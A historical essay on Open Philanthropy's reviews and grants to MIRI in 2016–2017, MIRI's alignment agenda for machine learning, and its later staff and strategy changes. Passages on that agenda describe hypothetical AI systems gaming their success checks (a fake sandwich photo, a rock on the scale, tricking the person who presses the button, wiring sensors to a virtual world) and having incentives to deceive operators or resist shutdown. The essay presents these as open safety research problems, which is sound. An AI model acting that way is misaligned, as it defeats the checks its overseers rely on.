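Before MIRI published logical induction, its researchers explained the result in person to two people working for Open Philanthropy, which was deciding whether to fund MIRI and had already spent months assessing its research. Open Philanthropy's review was mostly unfavourable, but the organisation still gave MIRI $500,000. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support*, a record kept by the foundation that funds most of Open Philanthropy's grants, dates the award to August 2016. In 2017 Open Philanthropy promised another $3.75 million over three years, largely because one more reviewer admired logical induction.

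The two organisations had been arguing about MIRI's plans since Karnofsky's 2012 critique. When MIRI (2016) announced the first grant, it listed their public exchanges. In one, from October 2013, Karnofsky discussed MIRI with Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser and two young researchers, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, who later judged MIRI's papers for Open Philanthropy.

### How the review worked

Soares wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum (*All of So8res's Comments + Replies*) that the evaluation began in the summer of 2015, when Karnofsky gave the job to Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for the risks of advanced AI. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda and how it related to safety. Nick Beckstead, another programme officer, led the investigation of the grant and questioned MIRI about its management, staffing and budget.

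Few people outside MIRI had the background to judge its work, so Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for five noteworthy results from the previous 18 months and had specialists review them. It wanted mainly work by newer staff, because a grant would pay for more new staff and it needed to know how useful they were likely to be. It also wanted to avoid older work because Paul Christiano, one of its technical advisers, had collaborated with MIRI and might have been reviewing his own research.

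| Result | Technical advisers | Outside reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Fallenstein and Kumar's paper on self-trust in the proof checker HOL | Two | One |
| Kosoy's unfinished draft on "optimal predictors" | Two | Two |
| *Inductive Coherence* | Two | Two |
| *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* | Two | Two |
| Logical induction, not yet written up | Christiano, with Dewey | None |

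The four technical advisers were Christiano, Steinhardt, Amodei and Chris Olah. The outside reviewers were seven computer science professors and one graduate student. Open Philanthropy did not explain why there were seven outside reviews but eight reviewers. MIRI had asked Open Philanthropy to keep logical induction confidential, so no outside reviewer saw it.

When the reviews were in, Beckstead, Dewey, Karnofsky and the advisers met for a day to discuss them.

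### What the reviewers thought of the mathematics

Open Philanthropy summed up the reviewed work as "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". After talking to its advisers, it compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisers thought a supervised student would be much faster.

The comparison is unflattering to results that MIRI had picked out as noteworthy. Seven people wrote the four papers, although several were students or had other jobs at the time. The comparison also leaves out everything MIRI did not submit.

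Fallenstein and Kumar's paper was the exception. It concerns a program that must check a new version of itself before installing it. Because of the Löbian obstacle, the program cannot simply trust a successor that uses the same logic, so Fallenstein and Kumar let the two logics differ slightly. Each logic assumes that a certain number of enormous infinite sets exist, and a program that assumes n + 1 of them can trust whatever a program that assumes n of them proves. A program that assumes ten such sets can approve a successor that assumes nine, which can approve one that assumes eight, and so on.

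The outside reviewer knew of no earlier general-purpose proof checker that could support a tower of this kind to any chosen depth. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world could start such a project immediately, and one of them could finish the programming in well under a year. The reviewer also noted that Fallenstein and Kumar had not tried their method on a real self-updating program and did not seem to have built the part that would check proofs inside HOL.

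*Asymptotic Convergence* received the worst reviews. One outside reviewer thought a competent graduate student could derive its main results "in a day or two". The other thought an expert would need a couple of weeks, plus a month or two to write a correct proof, and found gaps in MIRI's published proof. This reviewer suspected that MIRI could repair the gaps with considerable effort.

Reviewers were divided on Kosoy's draft, but neither outside reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* was much impressed. One complained that the algorithm's running time grows doubly exponentially, roughly like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, and suspected that a user could never work out how close its current probability was to the final one. The same reviewer wrote that MIRI's researchers were smart but had "no real computer science sensibilities", and admitted reading their other papers "not very carefully".

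### Whether it would make AI safer

The advisers also considered whether the research would reduce the risks of advanced AI even if it succeeded. They generally did not think that solving the problems of the agent foundations agenda would be crucial. They agreed most strongly that MIRI's work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, led to AI that transformed the world within 20 years.

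The advisers gave their reasons in anonymous reviews. One expected advanced AI to reason mostly by rules of thumb and to use logic only where convenient. Such a system would not need to prove theorems about its successor, so the obstacle Fallenstein and Kumar were trying to overcome would probably never arise. If it did, the adviser thought there were easier ways around it, such as giving each system enough extra axioms for a fixed number of successors.

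The adviser who reviewed *Inductive Coherence* argued that the paper was about making a reasoner powerful, which is different from making it safe. A system that misses a pattern can be safe if it accurately estimates its own uncertainty, and a system that satisfies the paper's condition might still treat a false claim as certain, as long as it would correct the mistake with more computing time. The adviser preferred work on faults in existing systems, such as the tendency of Q-learning, a common method of learning from rewards, to overestimate how well its options will turn out. Researchers had recently fixed this with a variant called double Q-learning.

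A third review, of *Asymptotic Convergence*, was more sympathetic to the general approach. The adviser who wrote it thought that systems with a better theory behind them were likely to be safer, which was "already a relatively good reason" to study logical uncertainty. But MIRI seemed to the adviser to be trying very hard to give a system the right model of the world. The adviser preferred to assume that designers would get the model partly wrong, and to make the system robust to their mistakes.

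Open Philanthropy considered its conclusion about relevance especially tentative. Some advisers thought versions of MIRI's research could be very valuable if pursued effectively.

### Why MIRI still received $500,000

Open Philanthropy considered paying MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years. This would have closed much of MIRI's funding gap and paid for four to six more full-time researchers. Open Philanthropy decided against this mainly because it doubted the value of the research they would do.

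Open Philanthropy also criticised how MIRI dealt with other people. MIRI often communicated in "idiosyncratic and undiplomatic ways", which Open Philanthropy believed had made some mainstream AI researchers dismiss the alignment problem. Others hesitated to work on safety for fear that colleagues would associate them with MIRI. Open Philanthropy also mentioned instances of unprofessional behaviour by MIRI staff but did not describe them.

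Open Philanthropy also worried about MIRI's distance from universities and from machine learning. Its intuition was that safety research works best alongside the most advanced machine learning, and it named Jessica Taylor as the only person at MIRI with much practical experience in the field. This was a little unfair to Patrick LaVictoire, who had worked on applied machine learning at Quixey before joining MIRI. Open Philanthropy did not expect the new machine learning agenda to solve the problem automatically, because MIRI might have less of an advantage in a subject many others already studied.

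Open Philanthropy gave several reasons for making a grant at all. The first was that it might have misjudged MIRI's research. Of its advisers, Christiano had thought about these questions the longest and was the most optimistic about MIRI. If he understood the work better than the others, the research was worth more than the average review suggested. Another reason was that the research was unlikely to attract much money from traditional funders.

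Open Philanthropy had several other reasons to support MIRI that did not depend on the five results. It had found that MIRI was writing in depth about the alignment problem as early as 2001, when very few others paid it much attention, and its advisers and decision-makers generally agreed that MIRI deserved some support for this. MIRI had also helped to start CFAR and the SPARC summer programme, both of which Open Philanthropy now funded. It brought new people into safety research, generally without taking them away from places where they would do more good. MIRI was also unusually pessimistic about the chances of making AI safe, and Open Philanthropy thought it was useful for some people in the field to have that attitude.

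Part of the money compensated MIRI for its work on the review. GiveWell customarily made "participation grants" to charities that gave up staff time for its evaluations, and MIRI had put in several times the usual effort. That effort alone would not have justified the full amount.

Open Philanthropy acknowledged that it could have made a case for any sum from nothing to $1.5 million a year. It chose $500,000 partly as a signal, since this was about what it expected to give academic groups in the field that were strong but not the strongest. It added that MIRI's research alone was not worth as much as those groups' research. It saw a strong chance of renewing the grant after a year. It planned a more in-depth review in two years, when it would probably want a clearer case for the research, impressive results from the machine learning agenda, or some other new benefit.

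### What MIRI had predicted

Before sending out the papers, Beckstead asked Soares to forecast the reviews. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, published his answers along with his replies to the reviewers. These were his odds for each outside review, which he said he had not thought about very hard:

| Paper | Bad | Indifferent | Good | What happened |
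|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-trust in HOL | 25% | 65% | 10% | Good |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Neither reviewer impressed |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 35% | 57% | 8% | Neither reviewer impressed |
| Optimal predictors | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed, counting the advisers |

Soares correctly predicted the overall tone of the reviews. If the four outside reviews of *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence* were independent, his odds implied a 54 per cent chance that none of them would be good (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.92 × 0.92). He also correctly predicted one specific complaint, that *Asymptotic Convergence* ignored the standard methods of its field.

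He was worse at predicting which paper would do well, giving the HOL paper only a 10 per cent chance of the praise it received. He had also written that he would be quite surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws. After one reviewer found gaps in a proof, he conceded that it was "a bit lax", and Taylor posted clarifications that filled in the missing steps.

Soares thought that another paper, on how agents can learn to predict one another, had at least a 40 per cent chance of a good outside review. It was not among the five that Open Philanthropy reviewed.

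### How Soares answered the reviewers

Soares accepted much of the criticism. He agreed that *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence* were not very interesting separately. MIRI cared about them because their approaches had turned out to be incompatible, and its attempts to combine them had led to logical induction. He had counted the two papers as one result in his forecast.

He did not accept that slow algorithms were a failure. Earlier theories of ideal prediction, such as Solomonoff's, cannot run on any computer and still don't cover mathematical conjectures. By comparison, an algorithm that takes doubly exponential time is progress, because a computer can in principle finish it.

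Soares answered the adviser who expected AI to rely on rules of thumb by saying that a rule of thumb approximates something. If that thing would not work, the approximation probably won't work well either. He accepted that a designer could avoid the HOL problem by allowing a fixed number of successors. But MIRI was studying the failure for what it might reveal about a deeper gap in the theory of reasoning, and was not planning to build a theorem-proving AI.

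Soares agreed that double Q-learning was good research, but he expected machine learning researchers to do such work without MIRI. MIRI looked for problems that suited neither universities nor companies.

Soares thought that two disagreements explained most of the difference between MIRI's views and the advisers'. He was more pessimistic than the advisers about aligning a very capable system whose reasoning nobody understood in principle, and more hopeful that basic research could change what kind of advanced AI people built first. If he is right about both, a theory of good reasoning is very valuable even if current systems don't use it. The theory is much less valuable if researchers can make deep learning safe by testing and correcting it, or if they will build advanced AI with deep learning whatever MIRI does.

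In an online question session in October (MIRI, 2016), Soares was asked for MIRI's main disagreements with Open Philanthropy's advisers, and he replied that the two sides disagreed about what those were. Christiano agreed with him that the difficulty of alignment without a proper theory was central, but some of the other advisers did not. Soares blamed himself for part of the confusion, saying he had overestimated how many concepts he shared with Open Philanthropy's staff and that this had wasted a lot of time.

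### Could the review have told good work from bad?

MIRI had warned Open Philanthropy that, without much more time to discuss the work, reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. If MIRI was right, the poor reviews were weak evidence that it had made little progress.

An unfavourable review can be weak evidence that research is bad. To take invented numbers, suppose a donor thinks MIRI's research is equally likely to be good or bad, and that reviewers would be unimpressed by 90 per cent of bad research and 80 per cent of good research. An unfavourable review then lowers her estimate of the probability that the research is good only from 50 to 47 per cent. If reviewers would be unimpressed by just 30 per cent of good research, the same review lowers it to 25 per cent.

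The reviewers seem to have judged technical difficulty reasonably well. They singled out one paper as hard, found real gaps in another, and mostly agreed with Soares about the two less substantial papers. But they made at least one mistake. An outside reviewer asked why *Asymptotic Convergence* had not used a simple standard method that gives more weight to forecasters with better records, but that method fails on the paper's example of coin tosses in ever larger batches.

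The review was poorly designed for judging how promising the research was. MIRI valued two of the papers mainly for the conflict between them, but the reviewers assessed each paper separately. The adviser who reviewed *Inductive Coherence* noticed the conflict and could imagine it leading to something more exciting. The conflict had already led to logical induction, but only Christiano and Dewey reviewed that result, based on a presentation. The reviewers therefore gave the least attention to MIRI's best work, partly because MIRI had asked for secrecy.

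The relevance of the work to AI safety was even harder to judge. Nobody in 2016 could check whether a theory of logical uncertainty would help with systems that did not exist yet. Open Philanthropy did not describe giving the reviewers similar papers by other safety researchers, so it is hard to know how many of those they would have liked. The advisers' opinions were also not fully independent, since one added to a review after talking to the other reviewers and another relied partly on an argument of Christiano's. They knew deep learning well, so their agreement about it is some evidence, but weaker evidence than four separate judgments would be.

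MIRI's own account of good research made the problem worse. In an email that Open Philanthropy saw before the review, Yudkowsky wrote that the techniques people would eventually use in a safe AI would "probably have very simple cores" and would seem obvious to a reviewer who had not struggled with the problem for years. He thought hard-looking proofs marked the places where MIRI was still confused. He also thought much of the benefit came from stating a problem clearly enough for others to see that it was open. For example, he considered it progress to go from joking about who holds an AI's off switch to seeing that nobody knows how to design an AI that does not care whether someone presses it.

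Both important and trivial ideas often look simple in hindsight. If MIRI expects successful work to produce easy results and sees difficult ones as a sign of confusion, then reviewers can learn little about its success by measuring difficulty, and a funder needs some other test. Soares suggested that MIRI's intuitions would become easier to judge over time, as it solved its chosen problems or failed to.

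### The grant of 2017

Logical induction was the first important test of this kind. After MIRI published it, Open Philanthropy received a very positive review from a machine learning researcher whom it did not name. Open Philanthropy said that the reviewer was interested in AI safety and was generally regarded as outstanding in machine learning, and that at least one of its close advisers shared this view. It had not previously found anyone so qualified who was so excited about MIRI's technical work.

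Open Philanthropy gave the review as one of two main reasons for its new grant of $3.75 million over three years. The other was that it had by then made several more grants in AI safety, so a large grant to MIRI was less likely to look like a special endorsement than in 2016.

The new grant was $1.25 million a year, two and a half times the first one and close to the $1.5 million a year that Open Philanthropy had rejected. Open Philanthropy wanted to provide about half of MIRI's budget, but $1.25 million was 59 per cent of MIRI's spending in 2017 and 34 per cent in 2018, when MIRI grew quickly.

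One review is a small basis for such a change. Open Philanthropy had looked before for someone with these qualifications who admired the work, and a funder who keeps looking will probably find one eventually. Open Philanthropy did not say how many other researchers had read *Logical Induction* and thought less of it. In the October question session, a member of MIRI's staff had predicted that the paper would appeal to machine learning researchers who already liked abstract theories such as AIXI, but probably not to others. One favorable review is consistent with that prediction and does not show what most researchers thought.

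Open Philanthropy added the review to the case it had already made in 2016, and would not generally have made such a grant on the strength of the review alone. Most of its advisers' opinions and arguments still left it sceptical of MIRI's research. But it now had a "much more robust" case for a weaker claim, that the research had a real chance of turning out to be extremely valuable. A funder can reasonably pay for research that will probably fail if success would be valuable enough, and one excellent judge's favourable opinion is better evidence that research has a chance of success than that it will probably succeed.

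The review also answered only part of the criticism. It was good evidence that MIRI could produce impressive theory, which the 2016 reviewers had doubted, but weaker evidence that the theory would make AI safer. Soares had said in October 2016 that logical induction was one step towards understanding good reasoning, not a tool for aligning AI systems.

Open Philanthropy later changed how it decided the size of its grants to MIRI. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* records a grant of $2,652,500 over two years and lists a committee on effective altruism organisations as the grant investigator. For a later grant of $7,703,750, Open Philanthropy saw much the same advantages and drawbacks as before and set the amount by combining the committee members' judgments.

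### Muehlhauser's position

According to Soares, Open Philanthropy began evaluating MIRI's research in the same summer that Muehlhauser left MIRI for GiveWell. Muehlhauser had promised to remain a donor and adviser to MIRI.

The public record does not show whether Muehlhauser advised his colleagues, stayed out of the decisions or had no occasion to do either. The main text of neither write-up mentions him. In the write-up of the first grant, Open Philanthropy attributed its judgments to Beckstead, Dewey and Karnofsky, named Beckstead and Dewey as the investigators, and discussed Christiano's past work with MIRI as a possible conflict of interest.

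This omission is not evidence that he concealed anything. Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy* requires investigators to report relevant relationships internally before anyone approves a grant. Open Philanthropy also used to publish these disclosures, but in August 2017 it generally stopped, and it removed most of the old ones from its website to protect the privacy of staff and grantees. It could have published a disclosure about Muehlhauser in 2016 and removed it a year later.

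The 2016 rules may also have differed from later ones. Under its 2025 policy, Open Philanthropy asks grant investigators to list former employers among their possible conflicts of interest. Depending on how serious a conflict is, the investigator may have to disclose it to the other people approving the grant, accept an independent reviewer or withdraw from the case.

The first decision does not look like favouritism, because Open Philanthropy published a harsh assessment of MIRI's main work and gave MIRI a third of the yearly sum it had considered. Personal goodwill could have influenced the other reasons for the grant more, such as MIRI's shared values and its early writing on alignment, because these were judgments that no outside reviewer checked. Christiano's position was also awkward, because he was the adviser most favourable to MIRI and the only one who had worked with it. Open Philanthropy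 had kept him from reviewing his own joint work, but he was one of only two people who assessed logical induction in 2016.

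## The machine learning agenda and the staff changes of 2016 and 2017

MIRI had already started a second research programme, on machine learning, when Open Philanthropy criticised its distance from the field. MIRI (2016) announced the programme on 4 May 2016, with Jessica Taylor in charge. She, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch made up half of the research team, and they planned to spend most of their time on it for at least a year. Fourteen months after the announcement, Taylor and LaVictoire had left MIRI, Critch was on leave, and MIRI had largely set the programme aside.

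### Why MIRI started a second programme

The agent foundations agenda took no position on when advanced AI would arrive or how it would work. But deep learning was improving fast, and MIRI wanted to know how to make AI safe if similar methods led to general intelligence. Taylor later wrote about MIRI's machine learning programme, "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems" (AAMLS), in *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda*. She recalled that around March 2016 she came to think safety researchers should spend more time on machine learning, and that some other researchers began to expect advanced AI sooner at about the same time.

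MIRI said in a discussion of its 2016 fundraiser that the programme assumed a relatively pessimistic scenario, in which there might be little time left for alignment research and developers might understand their most advanced systems not much better than they understood deep learning in 2016.

MIRI hoped to learn whether "task AI" was feasible. A task AI does a limited, assigned job and stops when the result is good enough. Nick Bostrom had contrasted this with a "sovereign" AI, which tries to make large-scale, long-term improvements to the world.

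The new subject also made it easier to work with other AI researchers, who could see its relevance more readily than that of logical uncertainty. Paul Christiano and Yudkowsky suggested many of the first ideas, and Taylor discussed them with Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. Christiano, Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt were the four technical advisers who reviewed MIRI's papers for Open Philanthropy.

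At MIRI's question session in October 2016, someone asked why an organisation that looked for neglected problems was moving into machine learning. Taylor replied that few people were working on the particular problems she had chosen. She accepted that others might reach them eventually, but said that would be too late if advanced AI came soon. Soares described the programme as a natural result of hiring researchers with their own views about alignment, not a change of strategy.

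### Eight problems

In July 2016, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) described in detail the eight problems that MIRI had listed in May. Some concern how to give a system the right goal, and others how to limit the damage if the goal is slightly wrong.

| Problem | What a solution would achieve |
|---|---|
| Inductive ambiguity identification | A system notices when its training examples do not settle a new case, and asks a person |
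| Robust human imitation | A system copies how a person would do a complex task |
| Informed oversight | A system gives its supervisor the information she needs to judge its work, such as whether it copied a story from another author |
| Generalizable environmental goals | A system pursues a goal in the world, and not just the right readings on its sensors |
| Conservative concepts | A system that makes burritos produces ordinary ones, even if tiny ones are cheaper |
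| Impact measures | A system that builds a house does not tear down the neighbours' houses for materials |
| Mild optimization | A system stops when it has done its job well enough |
| Averting instrumental incentives | A system has no reason to deceive its operators, resist shutdown or compete for resources |

The first three problems in the table are about keeping people closely involved in what a system does, and the other five are about systems that act on their own. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) illustrated the difference with a cooking robot that finds the fridge nearly empty and has to decide whether to cook the cat. A robot that can identify ambiguity asks its owner whether cats are food, while one with conservative concepts assumes they are not.

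To explain ambiguity, Taylor and her co-authors retold a well-known parable about a neural network that the US army had trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The Soviet tanks had all been photographed on sunny days and the American tanks on cloudy days, so the network had learned to measure brightness. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich told them about a similar case in his own laboratory, where a program seemed remarkably good at identifying bugs on microscope slides. It was relying on the bubbles in the slides, whose size depended on the day each slide was made.

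One remedy is for the program to keep every hypothesis that fits its examples and ask a person about pictures on which the hypotheses disagree. Researchers had proved that such methods work, but usually by assuming that new pictures resemble the old ones. That assumption fails if, for example, the Soviets learn about the program and start disguising their tanks.

Goals in the physical world raise a different difficulty. Suppose a robot has to put a sandwich in a room, and it checks its success with a camera, a scale and a button that a person presses. It could pass all three checks with a printed photograph, a rock of the right weight and a trick that makes the person press the button. Taylor and colleagues suggested that the robot should also consider what it would see later, since moving the camera would reveal the photograph. But a cleverer robot could connect its sensors to a virtual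 world in which the sandwich always looks real. They suggested dealing with this by considering what the robot could have observed just before it entered the virtual world, but they had not worked the idea out formally.

Side effects are also hard to define. If designers penalise a house-building robot for every change it makes to the world, it can improve its score by keeping the owner out of the house, because living there would change her life. The designers could exempt any change that the finished house causes, which would let the owner move in, but the exemption would also cover the harm if the house later fell down.

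### Quantilizers

Taylor had already proposed a method of mild optimization, the quantilizer, in a paper that MIRI released in November 2015, three months after she joined.

A simpler method is to have a system accept any plan that is good enough, but an extreme plan may also be good enough. If someone asks for at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9 per cent certainty, the first plan the system considers may be to make as many paperclips as physically possible, which meets the requirement.

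A quantilizer needs a trusted set of actions, such as those a careful person might choose, with a probability for each. It ranks the actions by their expected success in achieving the goal, keeps the best 1 per cent, and picks one of these at random.

Suppose the goal is to make money on the stock market, and the trusted set contains 10,000 equally likely plans. One of them would make a large profit by crashing the market, which would do $10 million of damage to other people. The designers do not know about this plan and have not told the system to avoid crashes.

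A system that picks any of the 10,000 plans at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing the crash, so its expected harm is $1,000. A quantilizer picks at random from the best 100. If the crash plan is among them, the chance is 1 in 100 and the expected harm is $100,000, which is 100 times as much. If the crash plan is the most profitable, a system that always takes the best plan will choose it and do $10 million of damage.

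The limit of 100 holds for any set of plans and any kind of harm. Let p(a) be the probability of action a in the trusted set, h(a) the harm it does, and q the fraction of the set that the quantilizer keeps. The quantilizer never chooses an action with a probability greater than p(a)/q. As long as no harm is negative:

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the trusted set

With q = 0.01, expected harm is at most 100 times that of the trusted set, and with q = 0.1 it is at most 10 times. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), no other method with the same limit on harm achieves the goal better. The designers do not have to know which plans are harmful, only that harmful plans are so rare in the trusted set that 100 times its expected harm would be acceptable.

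Quantilizers also avoid an objection to systems that settle for a good enough result. The easiest way for such a system to do its job might be to build a second system that pursues the best possible result. A quantilizer is unlikely to do this if a careful person would hardly ever do it.

Taylor showed that quantilizers do badly when they make many decisions in a row, partly because the increases in risk multiply. If a disaster requires two particular choices, and each is up to 100 times more likely than in the trusted set, the disaster can be 10,000 times more likely.

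Finding a suitable trusted set is harder still, and Taylor and her co-authors called this the main problem. A random plan from the set must be safe, and a random plan from its best 1 per cent must be likely to work. These conditions may conflict on the hardest tasks. If nobody knows how to cure a disease, even the best 1 per cent of a careful doctor's plans may all fail.

### The first year

In June 2016, after MIRI announced its eight problems but before it released the full paper, Amodei, Olah and several colleagues published a similar list, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They began with problems researchers could already study in existing systems. MIRI's list overlapped with theirs but was less tied to current systems and had less prior research to build on.

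MIRI planned to give the new programme about half of its research effort. According to the Timelines wiki, it held three workshops on machine learning and AI safety between August and December 2016 and a fourth in April 2017. In September 2016 it hired Ryan Carey, a data scientist, to help Taylor as an assistant research fellow, a junior post lasting one or two years. He wrote up results with Taylor and prepared software for a project with LaVictoire. MIRI also won a $75,000 grant for a project on corrigibility with Stuart Russell, but it cancelled the project because it could not find a postdoctoral researcher in time.

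Soares had predicted modest progress in 2016 on both of the programme's main subjects, error tolerance and how to specify what people value. MIRI rated the actual progress as "limited" on the first and "weak-to-modest" on the second. It explained that the work was at an early stage and that its researchers had spent much of the year writing up results. Logical induction took a lot of that time, and Taylor and Critch were among its authors.

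### The strategy of April 2017

In the spring of 2017 MIRI changed its plans again, because its senior staff now thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can reason about as well as people across many subjects, was likely to arrive sooner than they had believed. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) gave several reasons, including the growth in funding and the number of leading companies openly trying to build AGI. DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, had gone from losing to weak professionals to beating the best in a few months, without any major new idea. MIRI's researchers disagreed about dates, but together they still thought there was a medium-to-high probability that nobody would have built AGI by 2035.

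If AGI arrived soon, fewer new organisations would have time to become important first. MIRI therefore decided to direct more of its outreach to the leading companies and safety groups it already knew. It was also working on a research project with DeepMind.

Soares also went back to research, less than two years after he had stopped doing it full-time. He had begun handing daily management to Malo Bourgon a year earlier, and he now passed on much of his general communications work. He still set MIRI's strategy, but he had more time for technical problems and for deciding which ones the institute should work on.

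MIRI also planned to explore some new research directions without publishing the results, at least until late 2017, because it could not yet tell whether this work would help others build AGI faster. Secrecy would also spare researchers from weighing the risks of each new result. Soares therefore expected less public progress. On a scale from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"), he predicted a 3 for decision theory, a 2 for logical uncertainty and a 1 for everything else, including both subjects of the machine learning programme.

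### Why the machine learning programme stopped

On 4 July 2017, according to Timelines, MIRI announced that it would do relatively little work on the machine learning programme over the next year, citing Critch's leave and the departures of Taylor and LaVictoire. MIRI's new expectations should have helped the programme. If AGI was coming soon, it was more likely to resemble existing machine learning, which was the case Taylor had set out to study.

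Taylor's own account shows that the programme was in trouble before she left. The account had appeared by 16 June, when *June 2017 Newsletter* (Bensinger, 2017) listed it among MIRI's research updates. Taylor wrote that progress had been slow mainly because the problems were very hard. She had chosen them because they seemed important and "plausibly solveable", not because she had a strong sense of how to solve them. She and Carey had developed some ideas about ambiguity, but she now thought these were probably a dead end.

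Taylor compared this with logical uncertainty, where researchers had strong intuitions that a solution existed before Garrabrant found one, and could recognise a good result. For a problem like the sandwich, nobody had stated mathematically what a solution would be, so someone who preferred theory to experiments, as Taylor did, had little to work with. The programme was also trying to solve the whole alignment problem at once, including how to give a system the right goals, while the older agenda could make progress on separate parts.

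She also wrote that, although she officially led the programme, she had "mostly" worked on other things, including logical induction, the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Christiano, the safety of ideal methods of prediction, and wider questions of strategy. She thought this was mostly the right choice, but that it had made the official story "somewhat misleading".

Taylor spoke only for herself, and Carey and LaVictoire did work on the programme. But Taylor led it and was mostly doing other research, so donors who read in August 2016 that it would receive about half of MIRI's effort probably expected more work on it than MIRI did. Judging by Taylor's account, the programme probably would not have done well even if everyone had stayed.

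She had also changed her mind about one of the original reasons for the programme. In 2016 she had considered it a significant advantage that outsiders could understand the work. By 2017 she worried that researchers who tried to please outsiders would do worse research, because people who do not study alignment are less able to tell good work from bad. She still recommended the list of problems to newcomers.

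MIRI's main funder, Open Philanthropy, also had doubts about its foundational work. Three days after MIRI's announcement, Open Philanthropy's Daniel Dewey published his reasons for finding other approaches more promising, such as training AI to learn from people how to reason.

### Who came and who left

Carey was the only person to join the core research team in 2016, when MIRI slowed its hiring to let the previous year's recruits settle in. Several more joined in 2017, as others were leaving.

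| Date | Person | Change |
|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | Ryan Carey | Joined as assistant research fellow |
| Announced 31 March 2017 | Sam Eisenstat | Hired from Google as research fellow |
| Announced 31 March 2017 | Marcello Herreshoff | Hired from Google as research fellow |
| June 2017 | Tsvi Benson-Tilsen | Joined as full-time researcher |
| By July 2017 | Abram Demski | Joined as research fellow |
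| By July 2017 | Patrick LaVictoire | Left |
| By July 2017 | Jessica Taylor | Left |
| By July 2017 | Andrew Critch | On leave |
| By December 2017 | Jesse Liptrap | Hired as software engineer |
| By December 2017 | Nick Tarleton | Hired as software engineer |

Foresight Institute's *Tsvi Benson-Tilsen* gives the month of Benson-Tilsen's arrival. MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) confirmed the four new researchers and the two departures but gave no reasons for the latter. Taylor's explanation covers why she had stopped working on the machine learning programme, not why she left MIRI.

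In March 2017 MIRI had seven fellows and assistant fellows, the six from the end of 2015 and Carey. Four more researchers joined that spring and summer, which would have brought the total to eleven, above the goal of ten that MIRI had set in 2015. But two people left and one went on leave, so at most eight were at work. MIRI lost LaVictoire and Taylor, half of the researchers it had hired in 2015, within about two and a half years of the first one's arrival.

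The changes also moved the team back towards agent foundations. In October 2016, Bourgon had said he hoped the next few hires would be for machine learning, and that Demski would mostly work on agent foundations, the older agenda. Eisenstat had worked at Google on software that designs deep learning models, but he had studied mathematical logic at the University of Waterloo, and MIRI described his research interest as the foundations of reasoning and agency. Benson-Tilsen was on leave from a doctorate in logic at Berkeley.

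### Engineers and unpublished research

In December 2017, after receiving large donations that year, MIRI said it was starting to run several research programmes at once, as it had hoped to do since 2015. It continued to work on agent foundations and was also exploring new directions, where it wanted to try out ideas by writing software.

MIRI needed engineers for this work. Liptrap had spent four years at Google and had a doctorate in mathematics. Tarleton had been lead architect at Quixey, the search company where LaVictoire had once worked. MIRI expected engineers to be easier to find than researchers because they would not need to work as independently. It offered to pay suitable applicants whatever salary they needed, and it warned donors that most of the experiments would fail.

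Some of the machine learning programme continued in other forms. Garrabrant divided MIRI's work on agent foundations into four parts and put most of Taylor's problems into one, "robust delegation", which concerns how to hand a task to a trustworthy AI system. MIRI also still placed its hopes in task AI. In the scenario it thought most likely to end well, developers would build an AI with only the abilities it needed for a small number of scientific and engineering tasks and use it to end the immediate danger from AI. People could then take their time over larger decisions.

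The secrecy continued well past late 2017. In November 2018 Soares announced that MIRI would keep most of its research private by default. The exceptions included a long series by Demski and Garrabrant on agents that are part of the world they reason about, and the work of Edward Kmett, a well-known programmer who joined in 2018. Kmett told other programmers that working openly put more pressure on him, because people might judge all of MIRI by what he published.

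Secrecy made it harder for donors to decide whether MIRI deserved their money. MIRI's December fundraiser brought in $601,120 in 2019, down from $951,817 the year before. MIRI listed its secrecy policy among the possible causes, along with lower cryptocurrency prices and a change in US tax law, so it is unclear how much of the drop was due to secrecy.

The research directions MIRI began in 2017 did not succeed. In December 2020 Bourgon reported that progress had been slow and that MIRI needed to change course. MIRI had published so little of the work that outsiders could not check whether the ideas were poor, the problems too hard or the management at fault.

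### The end of most of the research

MIRI (2023) announced that technical research was no longer its top priority and that it would concentrate on explaining the dangers of AI to the public. In a discussion of the announcement, Bourgon wrote that Soares and Yudkowsky had lost hope in the research directions they had been most optimistic about and had found no new ones that gave them much hope. He added that it had been hard on the organisation to have both its founder and its chief executive show their despair so openly. Bourgon's criticism of his predecessor was unusually frank, though he also praised Soares's strengths.

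MIRI (2024) judged that alignment research, including its own, had made little progress compared with what was necessary. That summer it closed the agent foundations team, whose members included Garrabrant and Demski. MIRI (2024) wrote in its June newsletter that "parting ways made the most sense".

One reader was surprised, because MIRI wanted governments to pause AI development and the point of a pause is to gain time for research. The reader asked why MIRI would not at least help fund people working on problems it still thought someone had to solve. Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that the discussions leading to the decision had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year. By 8 August he had been out of work for a little over a month and had not yet found funding to continue.

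Later in 2024, a member of MIRI's communications team said that the organization still did some alignment research, "though much less than before" (MIRI (2024)).

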